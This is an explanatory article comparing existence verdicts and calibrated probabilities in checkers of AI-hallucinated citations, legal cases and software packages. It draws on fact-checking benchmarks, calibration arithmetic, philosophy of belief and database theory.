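# Existence verdicts and probabilities in fact-checking systems

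## Existence claims, verdicts and confidence scores

A checker is a system that takes a claim, or an item such as a cited paper, and reports whether it is true or real. Computer scientists first built checkers to help journalists test what politicians say. People now also use them to check whether items exist, because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes cites papers, court cases, software packages and people that do not exist. An existence claim is a claim that such an item is real. A checker can respond to it with an existence verdict (exists, does not exist, or unknown) or with a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1. Software often converts one into the other without indicating that it has done so, though they carry different information.

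### Invented items

Researchers call a model's confident errors hallucinations, but they define the term differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for plausible falsehoods. When they asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title that sounded like a machine learning thesis. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) also includes statements that an expert could not verify. The difference matters for checkers that can answer "unknown", because a reference that nobody can trace is a hallucination under the wider definition but may not be one under the narrower definition.

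Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to two causes. The first is that some facts follow no pattern. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that did not learn the date in training can only produce a plausible one. They prove a lower bound for the first stage of training: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second cause is how models are tested. Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing leads to higher scores. Volume numbers, lists of authors and DOIs (the permanent codes that publishers assign to papers) are about as arbitrary as birthdays.

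An invented item is simpler to expose than the many falsehoods that take judgement, because one can often settle whether it exists before asking whether it supports anything. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, distinguishes invented cases, which a free lookup tool catches, from real cases cited for points they do not make, which only a careful reading catches. One Utah petition apparently had both faults. According to Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, its *Royer v. Nelson* existed only in ChatGPT's output, and other cases it cited were irrelevant or impossible to verify. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes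 a checker for scientific manuscripts that also tests whether a source exists before testing whether it supports the claim.

Some kinds of items can be checked for existence more conclusively than others. For software packages, the check is nearly exact, because nobody can install a package by name from a registry that does not list it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, compared the package names in code from five models with the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the mentions referred to a package that did not exist when the model wrote the code.

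No single registry holds every paper, so *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reference as fabricated when it matches nothing in four indexes even after manual review. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses had a fabricated reference, 31.8% were correct in every bibliographic field the study evaluated, and about a third were neither fabricated nor fully correct.

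Existence claims about people are harder still. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, audited the reference lists of 50 survey papers on language models and found real AI systems credited to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and "Johnson, Peter; Davis, Emily". People called George Smith certainly exist, but none of them wrote the cited paper, so an existence claim about a person needs a description as well as a name.

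### One reference, two checkers

İlter also found a reference to "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling", attributed to Zhang, Chen and Zhao in the main proceedings of EMNLP 2024. The entry has a DOI in the correct form for that venue. A real method called REPE exists, but Zhu, Cheng and four others published it under a quite different title, among the short papers of ACL 2024. İlter calls such an entry a chimeric reference because its plausible, partly real parts together describe a publication that does not exist.

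Suppose a first checker looks up the DOI, title and authors in several indexes and returns "does not exist". An editor can immediately remove the reference or ask the author where it came from. If the checker also shows the nearest record it found, the editor can cite the real REPE paper instead. A single copy of the cited paper would refute the verdict.

It can also be disputed, since REPE does exist in a sense and the entry merely garbles it. İlter decides by how much is wrong, and counts an entry as a metadata error if it points to an identifiable work but changes the title or one author's name. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for citation checkers, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) report that conferences have not agreed on whether a real work with a wrong venue is a hallucination, and that changing the definition changes which checker comes first. A verdict is unclear unless the checker has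 a clear rule for what counts as the same item.

Now suppose a second checker, a trained model that reads the entry and looks nothing up, returns 0.13 as the chance that the paper is real. If this score is a calibrated probability, about 13 in 100 of the references that receive it exist. An editor who can't check every reference can use the scores to decide which to examine first. An editor who is more worried about accusing an honest author than about printing a fake reference can also require a lower score before flagging one. But the score doesn't identify what is wrong with the reference, and the checker provides no matching record to inspect. If the score isn't calibrated, it may still rank references by how likely they are to exist, but even that ranking may be unreliable.

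### Four numbers called confidence

Whether 0.13 is a probability depends on where it came from, and documentation uses the word "confidence" for at least four different things.

A language model can give a confidence score with its verdict. Kim and colleagues compared the confidence of twelve models with how often their verdicts on references were right. The average gap ranged from about 4 percentage points for the best model to about 32 for the worst, so a score of 0.9 is far more reliable from some models than from others. The score usually expresses confidence in the verdict, so 0.9 beside "hallucinated" means a 0.1 probability that the reference is real.

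Many lookup tools report text similarity. İlter used a ratio based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into another, and accepted a match at 85% and a partial match from 50%. These percentages measure how similar the titles are, not how likely the reference is to be real. One fabricated entry in the audit adds "with GPT-4" to the title of a real paper, Self-Refine, and gives the correct arXiv identifier but an invented list of authors. Conversely, İlter examined 57 references whose titles differed from the nearest record but whose authors matched, and 54 of them were real.

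A trained classifier's output looks more like a probability, and programmers often label it as one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a classifier that assigns Python packages a "P(fake)". Many of the packages it flagged are listed in the Python registry, and the examples in the paper scored from 0.55 to 0.99, with "Fastyaml" at 0.99. Two features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, carry 82% of the classifier's weight, so the score in effect measures whether a package looks neglected or suspicious, not the probability that it is missing. Such a score is still useful because attackers register names that models tend to invent and fill the packages with malware.

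A calibrated probability is a score that matches observed frequencies, so about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true. Calibration has to be established by testing. Any of the other three numbers may turn out to be calibrated, or may become so after adjustment, but you can't tell from the number alone whether anyone has tested it.

NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a clear case of a score that is not a probability. The company's guardrail software checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, and one of these checks uses a language model to judge whether retrieved passages support the answer. The software converts the model's yes or no into 1.0 or 0.0. The stated reason is to keep the interface consistent with methods that do return a score, such as AlignScore, a model trained to rate factual consistency. The example configuration blocks any answer that scores below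 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.1 or 0.9 would have the same effect because only two values are possible. The software also returns 0.0 if the model reaches its output limit before giving a yes or no. This is a cautious choice for a filter, since it blocks the answer, but it means that 0.0 can indicate either that the passages do not support the answer or that the check never finished, and neither makes it certain that the answer is false.

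### Supported, refuted, not enough information

Existence verdicts resemble the verdicts used in automated fact-checking, where researchers have debated labels for longer. The simplest systems call a claim true or false, while others use the graded scales of fact-checking organisations. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) lists one dataset with six labels and another whose claims come with two to 27. These scales differ from confidence scores, since "half true" describes how much of a claim is accurate, whereas 0.5 is the probability that the claim is true. Existence verdicts don't need a graded scale because a court case cannot partly exist.

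*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) labels claims as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, and these three labels remain typical. Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, then labelled each one. If they chose Supported or Refuted, they had to record the sentences that justified the label. They used NotEnoughInfo for claims that Wikipedia could not settle. The rule was strict. A sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer leaves the claim "Shakira is Canadian" at NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships.

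Good sources can also disagree about claims from real public debate. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked, and added a fourth label for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but leave out important context. The four labels are still used, for example in *ClaimCheck* (2025), but *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) combines claims with conflicting evidence and those without enough evidence under one label, "unverifiable". This makes systems easier to compare, but hides whether sources disagreed or there was too little evidence.

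| Source | Positive | Negative | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues, claims | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo |
| Eldifrawi and colleagues, claims | supported | contradicted | unverifiable |
| Kim and colleagues, references | VERIFIED | HALLUCINATED | UNCERTAIN |
| *RefVerifier*, references | validated | suspicious | unvalidatable |
| Churilov, packages | EXISTS | ABSENT | UNKNOWN |

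Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for systems that work from evidence, because these systems rarely assess the evidence itself. They measure whether a claim agrees with a source that is assumed to be reliable, such as an encyclopedia or a search engine. The same claim can therefore get a different verdict when the evidence changes. Eldifrawi and colleagues ran three language models on AVeriTeC claims with new evidence from the web, and for 57 claims all three models gave the same verdict, which contradicted the dataset's label.

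The same caution applies to existence claims, especially negative ones. An index record of a paper is fairly direct evidence for "exists". An empty search result would get only NotEnoughInfo under the Shakira rule, since no source has denied that the paper exists. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which labels references Supported, Partial or Unsupported, acknowledges that a work may look unsupported only because its index has not added it yet. A checker can infer "does not exist" from "not found" only by assuming that the index would list the item if it were real. That assumption is easy to accept for REPE, because the proceedings of one conference form a finite list that anyone can read through. It is much weaker for an old thesis or a working paper.

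### Measures on one hundred references

In this invented example, one checker gives verdicts on 100 references, 10 of which are fabricated, and a second checker estimates the probability that each reference is real. To keep the arithmetic short, the second checker uses only three scores, and each score covers the same references as one of the first checker's verdicts.

| | "Does not exist" | "Unknown" | "Exists" | All |
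|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Real | 4 | 6 | 80 | 90 |
| All | 12 | 7 | 81 | 100 |
| Second checker's score | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.99 | |

The base rate is the share of fabricated items among all items checked, here 10%. The detection rate is the share of fabricated items that the checker flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of real items that it flags, 4 of 90, or 4.4%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fabricated, 8 of 12, or 67%. Coverage is the share of items for which the checker gives an answer other than "unknown", 93%. Studies differ on how to treat "unknown" answers, or abstentions. Kim and colleagues leave them out when scoring language models, which would raise the detection rate here to 8 of 9, or 89%.

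Precision, the share of flags that are correct, matters most to someone whose reference is flagged, and it depends heavily on the base rate. If the detection and false alarm rates stay the same and the base rate drops to 2%, which Kim and colleagues treat as realistic for a conference, only about one flag in four is correct. At the 0.14% that İlter found in survey papers, about one in forty is. Test collections have much higher base rates. More than half the entries in the main splits of HALLMARK are fabricated, and 62% of the claims in AVeriTeC's test set are refuted. Precision figures from such collections therefore do not carry over to ordinary manuscripts.

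Calibration concerns the bottom row. Of the 12 references that scored 0.13, four (33%) are real, so the score is 20 points too low. Of the seven that scored 0.50, six are real, so "unknown" references were real more often than their score implied. The score for the 81 at 0.99 is almost exactly right. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each group. Here it is 0.05, close to the level that Kim and colleagues call excellent. The large group of easy references pulls the average down and hides the 20-point error in the group where somebody might be accused of inventing a source.

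## What a verdict says that a probability does not, and the reverse

In the invented example of one hundred references, one checker answered "unknown" for seven, and the other scored the same seven 0.50. These answers differ in content, although they look interchangeable and programmers often replace one with the other. "Exists" and 0.98 also differ in content. Whether to ask for a verdict or a probability depends on what someone needs to do with the result.

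### "Unknown" and one half

An editor who receives only a probability of 0.5 can't tell why the checker failed to settle whether a paper is real, or what to do about it. If the checker found no evidence, the next step is to search elsewhere. If it found evidence on both sides, such as a DOI that leads to a paper with the cited title but different authors, the next step is to ask a person to compare the records. If the index timed out before the search finished, the next step is to run the query again.

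Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 methods of detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets. One method prompts a model to rate its confidence, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its own answer is correct. A program then searches the reply for a number and records a "neutral" 0.5 if it can't extract one. An unreadable reply therefore gets the same score as one that reports a confidence of 0.5. This score isn't neutral in practice, because the benchmark measures how well the scores rank wrong answers above right ones. If a model usually reports 0.9, its unreadable replies rank among its most doubtful answers. Another method prompts the model to grade its answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". When the program finds neither a usable probability nor a readable grade, it stops with an error, which is less convenient but won't be mistaken for a judgement.

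A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who knows that a euro coin is fair and knows almost nothing about an ancient coin. If she has to give one probability for heads, she will say 0.5 for both. The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Sophia's evidence is balanced in both cases, but only her evidence about the euro has any weight. Brian Skyrms and Hannes Leitgeb reply that probability does capture this difference, because a few tosses would change her estimate a great deal for the ancient coin and hardly at all for the euro. This is a good reply in Sophia's case, because she has a disposition to revise her estimate as well as the estimate itself. But a program that receives only 0.5 from a checker cannot tell how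 much new evidence should change that estimate.

In Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, belief in a claim and belief in its negation need not add up to 1. Sophia can give 0 to heads and 0 to tails for the ancient coin, while giving 1 to "heads or tails" because she is sure it won't land on its edge. For the euro she gives 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting both beliefs from 1 gives a measure of her ignorance, which is total for the ancient coin and zero for the euro.

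Subjective logic, a later system, represents this remainder as a separate number. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a definition in which an opinion about a claim has four parts: belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u*, and a base rate *a*, which is the probability of the claim before any evidence. Here the base rate is the share of real items, not of fabricated ones. The first three parts add up to 1. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) explains that an opinion is turned into a single probability by multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate and adding the result to the belief: *P* = *b* + *a* × *u*.

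Existence verdicts and probabilities are both special cases of such opinions. According to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), *b* = 1 means "true", *d* = 1 means "false", *b* + *d* = 1 gives an ordinary probability, and *b* + *d* = 0 expresses complete ignorance. These opinions can be drawn as a triangle with "exists", "does not exist" and "unknown" at its corners. Probabilities lie on the edge between "exists" and "does not exist", and the score 0.5 is the midpoint of that edge, opposite the "unknown" corner.

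Suppose a checker has found *r* pieces of evidence that a paper is real and *s* pieces that it isn't. A common rule sets *b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), so the uncertainty *u* shrinks as evidence of either kind accumulates.

| Evidence for and against | *b* | *d* | *u* | *P* if *a* = 0.5 | *P* if *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
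| 1 for, 1 against | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 for, 4 against | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

With a base rate of 0.5, all three opinions give the same probability, although one rests on no evidence and another on eight pieces. The last column shows another problem with defaulting to 0.5. If 90% of references are real, a checker that has learned nothing about a reference should estimate a 0.90 probability that it is real. Reporting 0.5 instead lowers the odds that the reference is real from 9:1 to 1:1, as if the checker had found substantial evidence of fabrication.

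In subjective logic, a timeout and a completed but uninformative search both leave the uncertainty *u* at 1, so a checker still has to record failed lookups separately. The evidence counts are also hard to justify, since two indexes that copied the same record do not provide two pieces of evidence.

### Models that choose a side

Labels for missing and conflicting evidence help only if the checker uses them. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested language models on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset that has a label for conflicting evidence. Annotators had labelled 150 of the claims as conflicting, 35 as "not enough evidence" and the other 100 as supported or refuted. Each model received the evidence the annotators had collected, so a poor search could not make it miss one side. The prompt described the conflicting label in detail, told the model not to reduce a conflict to one side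 and included three worked examples.

Even so, all four models that Xu tested individually often declared conflicting claims supported or refuted. Mistral Small 4 did so for 21.3% of the 150 claims, GPT-5.6 Terra for 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 for 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b for 48.0%. When the prompt only named the four labels and briefly explained them, the rates rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%. The models also gave one of these two verdicts on 8.6% to 28.6% of the claims that lacked evidence, but these figures are rough because there were only 35 such claims.

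Confidence scores didn't reliably distinguish claims with conflicting evidence. A panel of three older models, deciding by majority vote, answered "refutes" to the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" with a mean confidence of 0.96. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Over all 28 conflicting claims on which the panel chose a side, its mean confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 when it correctly chose a side on other claims. Any cut-off that removed most of these errors would also have removed many correct verdicts. The models were confident about which side was stronger, but a single number can't also show that there was evidence on both sides.

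Some of the models identified the conflict when Xu showed them the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether it supported both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, each time quoting a passage from both sides. This suggests asking a model for the evidence on each side as a separate output, instead of expecting the verdict to reflect it. Making the models list the evidence before giving a verdict reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four, but GPT-5.6 Terra gave 11 more wrong "conflicting" labels alongside 17 fewer one-sided verdicts.

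The percentages depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which may not be reliable for this class. Xu planned a human review but completed only a trial with two reviewers and 20 claims. One reviewer judged three claims to be truly conflicting and the other judged two, with no claim in common. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable verdicts, and plenty of people would call the claim about face masks false. The effect of changing the prompt is better evidence than any single rate, because Xu compared the same claims under the same labels.

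### Fifty references at once

An editor usually wants to know whether a whole reference list is real. Suppose a paper has fifty references, each real with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all fifty are real is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the list probably contains at least one fabrication. If the checker had converted each score to "exists", its fifty verdicts would together imply that the whole list is real.

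This is a version of the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg put forward in 1961. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, describes a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so if high confidence is enough for rational belief, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If it is also rational to believe whatever follows from one's beliefs taken together, it is rational to believe that no ticket will win, even though everyone knows that one will. The related preface paradox is closer to the case of a bibliography. An author has good reason to believe each statement in a book, but also to admit in the preface that some of them must be wrong.

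Many philosophers respond by denying that believing each of several claims always justifies believing them all together. Silva points out that twelve independent claims, each 90% likely, have only a 0.28 probability of all being true. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) partly restores the joining of conclusions, as a "lossy" rule. For a checker, this means that each "exists" verdict covers only its own item, and fifty of them don't certify the list. That policy is sound, but the software has to display it, because people who see fifty green ticks will assume that every item on the list exists.

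*The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality* (Nelkin, 2000) argues instead that it isn't rational to believe that a particular ticket will lose, because the evidence is only statistical. This argument would deal with verdicts based on base rates, but it doesn't help much with lookups. An index record is evidence about one particular paper, but indexes contain mistakes, and the chance of relying on at least one mistaken record grows with the length of the list. Another option is to require certainty before believing anything, but a checker that followed this rule would almost never answer "exists".

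Formal theories can also keep the rule for joining beliefs. Wolfgang Spohn's theory replaces probabilities with ranks of disbelief, and one believes a set of claims as firmly as the weakest of them. A list of references would then be as secure as its least secure entry, however long the list is. This suits claims that are settled for practical purposes, but it underestimates the risk that the list contains a mistake when a checker makes occasional, unrelated errors.

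The figure of 0.36 assumes that fabrications are independent. If exactly one reference in every list of fifty were fabricated, each reference would still have a 0.98 chance of being real, but no list would be entirely real, as in the lottery. If every list were either entirely real or entirely fabricated, 98% of lists would contain no fabrication. Scores for individual references therefore don't determine the probability that a whole list is real, though the expected number of fabrications per list is one in every case. Readers can make the same calculations from verdicts if the checker's developers publish its error rates. In the invented example, one of the 81 references marked "exists" was fabricated. At that rate, and assuming independence, a list of fifty "exists" verdicts has a 54% chance of containing no fabrication.

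### Evidence about this reference

An editor might know that 98% of the references submitted to a conference are real and still object to a checker that marks a reference as real for that reason alone. Legal scholars have debated a similar reaction for decades. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, consider two cases in which a bus causes harm. In the first, an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company, and the law allows a court to find against the company on this evidence. In the second, nobody saw the bus, but the company owns 70% of the buses in town. Most people think a court shouldn't rule against the company in the second case, although the probability is the same.

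Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that individual evidence is causally connected in a suitable way to the fact in question. The witness says "blue" because the bus looked blue, whereas the company's market share has nothing to do with this accident. Enoch and colleagues appeal to sensitivity, which *Sense and “Sensitivity”* (Enoch and Fisher, 2015) describes as a requirement that a belief respond to the truth. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have said "blue", but the market share would have been the same.

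A successful lookup has both properties. Crossref has a record of a paper because a publisher registered it, and if the paper had never existed, there would normally be no record. The 98% figure would barely change if this reference were fabricated. A model that scores references by their wording also relies largely on statistical evidence, since it estimates how often similar-looking references are real. Such a model may be badly wrong about a well-made chimeric reference such as the REPE entry.

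The distinction matters to editors in practice. If 20 of 1,000 references are fabricated, a checker that always answers "exists" is right 98% of the time but catches none of the fabrications. A lookup that errs on 2% of real references and 2% of fabricated ones is also right 98% of the time, but it catches nearly all 20 and raises about 20 false alarms.

A statistician could reply that probability theory already covers this. The base rate gives a starting estimate, and a record in an index raises it because such a record is far more likely if the paper is real. The distinction between the base rate and the individual evidence is lost only when a checker reports the final probability without the evidence that changed it. This reply seems right, and it weakens the claim that individual evidence provides something probabilities can't express. It also gives a reason to ask a checker for its starting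 estimate and for what the lookup added.

Legal scholars disagree about sensitivity too. Michael Pardo argues that the law should focus instead on safety, meaning roughly that a belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their account and question the value of safety, but they also doubt that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy. Courts do sometimes accept statistics. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan appeals court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because the company owned 90% of such trucks.

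An "exists" verdict is usually sensitive, though less so if the index creates records from other papers' reference lists, which can contain copied fabrications. A "does not exist" verdict, however, is sensitive only if the index is close to complete. Otherwise the search might have found nothing even if the paper existed, and the editor may learn little more from the verdict than from the base rate.

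### What a verdict leaves out

If a checker answers "exists" for every score above 0.9, it gives the same verdict at 0.91 and at 0.999. If the scores are calibrated, about 90 of every 1,000 references scored 0.91 are fabricated, compared with about one of every 1,000 scored 0.999. A student compiling a reading list may accept either, but a lawyer about to file a brief should look up every reference scored 0.91. Readers who have the scores can choose a threshold based on how much harm an error would do them. They can't recover the scores from the verdicts.

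The lost information also matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose an editor learns something that is 20 times as likely if a reference is fabricated as if it is real, for example that the supposed author has never heard of the paper. A probability of 0.91 that the reference is real corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. Dividing these by 20 gives about 1 to 2, or a probability of 0.34. The same evidence lowers a probability of 0.999 only to 0.98. The editor should now suspect the first reference and still largely trust the second, but could not know this from two verdicts of "exists".

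These calculations require calibrated scores. For the worst-calibrated model that Kim and colleagues tested, the difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.999 may be meaningless. In that case, a plain verdict omits little useful information and doesn't imply precision that the checker lacks.

### Exact checks for exact questions

Some engineers think that a checker should not use a language model to judge existence. Their rule, in a version from July 2026, is deterministic verification for deterministic questions, where "deterministic" means that fixed rules always give the same output for the same input. Whether a DOI leads to a record, or a quoted sentence appears in a document, is a yes-or-no question that a simple program can answer without the uncertainty a model would introduce. A model trained on much the same text as the one that wrote the reference may also accept the same plausible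 invention, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reference exists. When a fixed rule gives a wrong result, an engineer can find and change it. On this view, models should judge only questions that need interpretation, such as whether a real source supports a claim.

Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompts and claims, using settings meant to remove randomness. The services returned the same verdict for only 217 of 279 claims. An editor who rejects a manuscript because of such a verdict may be unable to reproduce the verdict.

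The argument is strongest when a complete registry exists and everyone agrees on what counts as the same item. Python packages come close to meeting both conditions. References often don't, because a working DOI proves only that some work exists. A program that checked only the identifier would have approved the altered Self-Refine entry in İlter's audit. Fixed rules can also compare titles and authors, but somebody has to decide how much difference to allow, and the program will apply that decision consistently even if it is a bad one.

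The advocate who made the argument in July 2026 also tested a rule-based checker in a small simulation. The checker gave each citation 100 points and subtracted penalties for features such as the age of the source, a suspicious web domain or wording typical of conspiracy theories. It rejected any citation that scored below a threshold and accepted the rest. In a first run of 100 trials with only genuine citations, it rejected none. In a second run with about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated or conspiratorial ones, it rejected 19, all of them fabricated.

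The checker also accepted the other 33 fabricated citations. These made up 41% of the 81 citations it accepted, compared with 52% of those it received, so its approval was very weak evidence that a source existed. Its rules could detect some signs of a bad source, but none could confirm that a source existed, and the checker accepted citations when it found no warning signs. It never consulted a registry, so the simulation provides little evidence about how well lookups work. It does show that a deterministic program can test for something other than what its users care about.

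The checker raised no false alarms on about 148 genuine citations, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, if only 2% of references were fabricated and the checker detected 37% of the fabrications, as it did in this test, about three in four of its rejections would be wrong. The test was also easy, because the genuine citations came from well-known institutions and many of the rejected ones contained obvious conspiracy language.

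The same advocate recommends that the program mark each citation as verified, rejected or unresolved, using "unresolved" for any it cannot confirm. Under that rule, the simulated checker would have rejected 19 citations, verified none and left 81 unresolved for somebody to look up.

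## Looking an item up and deciding that it does not exist

To look up a reference, a checker extracts its fields, chooses indexes, queries them, decides whether any record matches, compares the remaining fields and gives a verdict. A mistake at any of these steps, or a gap in the indexes, can make a real paper look invented.

### From a reference to a verdict

Extracting the fields of a reference is easy when an author supplies a BibTeX file, a text format that labels the title, authors and year. In a PDF, a reference is unlabelled text that may continue in another column or on another page. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that finds the reference list, rejoins broken references and uses a small trained model to label the title, the authors and 16 other fields. CiteTracer, the tool presented in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026),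 also gives a language model an image of each reference so that the model can correct misread characters. One wrong character in a DOI is enough to make a later query fail.

The choice of indexes depends on subject, cost and confidentiality. HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, which cover computational linguistics, preprints and computer science. Most medical papers are in none of the three. It works offline because reviewers are often not allowed to upload a confidential manuscript. CiteTracer starts with the cheapest source and moves on only if necessary. It checks the references it has already confirmed, then any links in the reference, then eight scholarly sources at once, and finally searches the web.

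Queries usually start with identifiers. In İlter's audit of survey papers, the program first checked whether a cited DOI existed in the DOI system and fetched its registered title. For an arXiv identifier, it compared the cited title with both the latest and original titles, since authors rename their preprints. If neither identifier confirmed the reference, the program searched Crossref and OpenAlex.

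Most checkers then match on the title, because titles usually appear in full, whereas authors' names are shortened to initials or "et al.", conferences have several abbreviations, and many references have no DOI. HalluCiteChecker requires a similarity of 0.9. İlter accepted 85%, but also required every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record. Without that condition, two long titles that differ only in their key term would match.

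CiteTracer then compares the other fields, ignoring differences in case, punctuation and known abbreviations, and marks each field as a match, a mismatch or missing. If a single record matches every field, CiteTracer accepts the reference. Otherwise, a language model judges whether each difference is a variant spelling, a gap in the record (such as missing page numbers) or a real contradiction.

The tools differ most in their verdicts. HalluCiteChecker reports every reference whose title it couldn't match. CiteTracer sorts references into "real", "potential" and "hallucinated", and names the field that is wrong. Its "potential" class covers nicknames, blog posts and other non-academic sources, and details not recorded in any public source.

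CiteTracer stops searching as soon as the evidence supports "real", but it doesn't stop early to call a reference hallucinated. This is sound because one good record is enough to establish that a paper exists, even if later searches fail. Failed searches establish that a paper doesn't exist only if one of the indexes would have to contain it if it existed. Otherwise, the system needs evidence that contradicts the reference.

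In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley describes a published article that cites "Momentum-space topology in materials" by T. Holder and others in volume 12 of *Nature Communications*. Tobias Holder has published on related topics in that journal, so the reference would look plausible even to an expert. Morley recommends opening the journal's own page for the cited volume and issue. That page lists every paper in the issue, so a paper's absence from it is far stronger evidence that the paper does not exist than absence from a general index. If a different article occupies the cited pages, that record also contradicts the reference. Morley works for a company that sells citation checking, but anyone can repeat this check.

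### The closed-world assumption

In computer science, the closed-world assumption is the rule that whatever a database does not contain is false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates it with an airline. If the airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that the flight doesn't connect those cities. The rule is convenient because false statements far outnumber true ones, and the airline doesn't have to list every route it doesn't fly. Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, a statement missing from the database may be true or false.

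Reiter says the rule presumes total knowledge of the domain. If a database omits something only because its owners don't know whether it is true, the rule will treat it as false. He also proves that indefinite answers cannot arise under the rule, so a checker that adopts it never needs to return "unknown" once a search has finished.

The rule can also contradict the database. Suppose an index records that a paper appeared in one of two journals, but not which one. Nobody can prove from the index that it appeared in the first journal, or that it appeared in the second, so under the rule both claims are false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proves that this can't happen in a database made up only of definite facts and simple if-then rules. Bibliographic indexes consist mostly of definite facts, so the practical difficulty is whether they are complete.

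An airline's timetable is complete because the airline decides which flights exist. The same is true of a package registry, where registering a name makes the package available under it, and of the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. The domain name system's response code NXDOMAIN means that neither the requested name nor any name under it exists (Bortzmeyer and Huque, 2016, *NXDOMAIN*). A checker can distinguish this response from a server's failure to reply.

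A checker has to know the conventions of the system it queries. *Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC*, by Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson, describes a way to produce small, cryptographically signed responses about names that don't exist. Taken literally, such a response means that the name exists but has no data of the requested type, so a program that didn't know the convention would return "exists" for a name nobody has registered.

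Even if a registry is complete, an item found in it may also not be the one the model meant. Raj and Sahu searched the Python registry for the package names behind 179 flags and found entries for half of them, including "pil" and "skimage", although the well-known projects are registered as Pillow and scikit-image. Registration is free, and even the most reliable model Churilov tested invented 605 different names that somebody could register. A correct verdict of "does not exist" can therefore change to "exists" a week later, even though the package is no more genuine, so a checker should record the date of each lookup.

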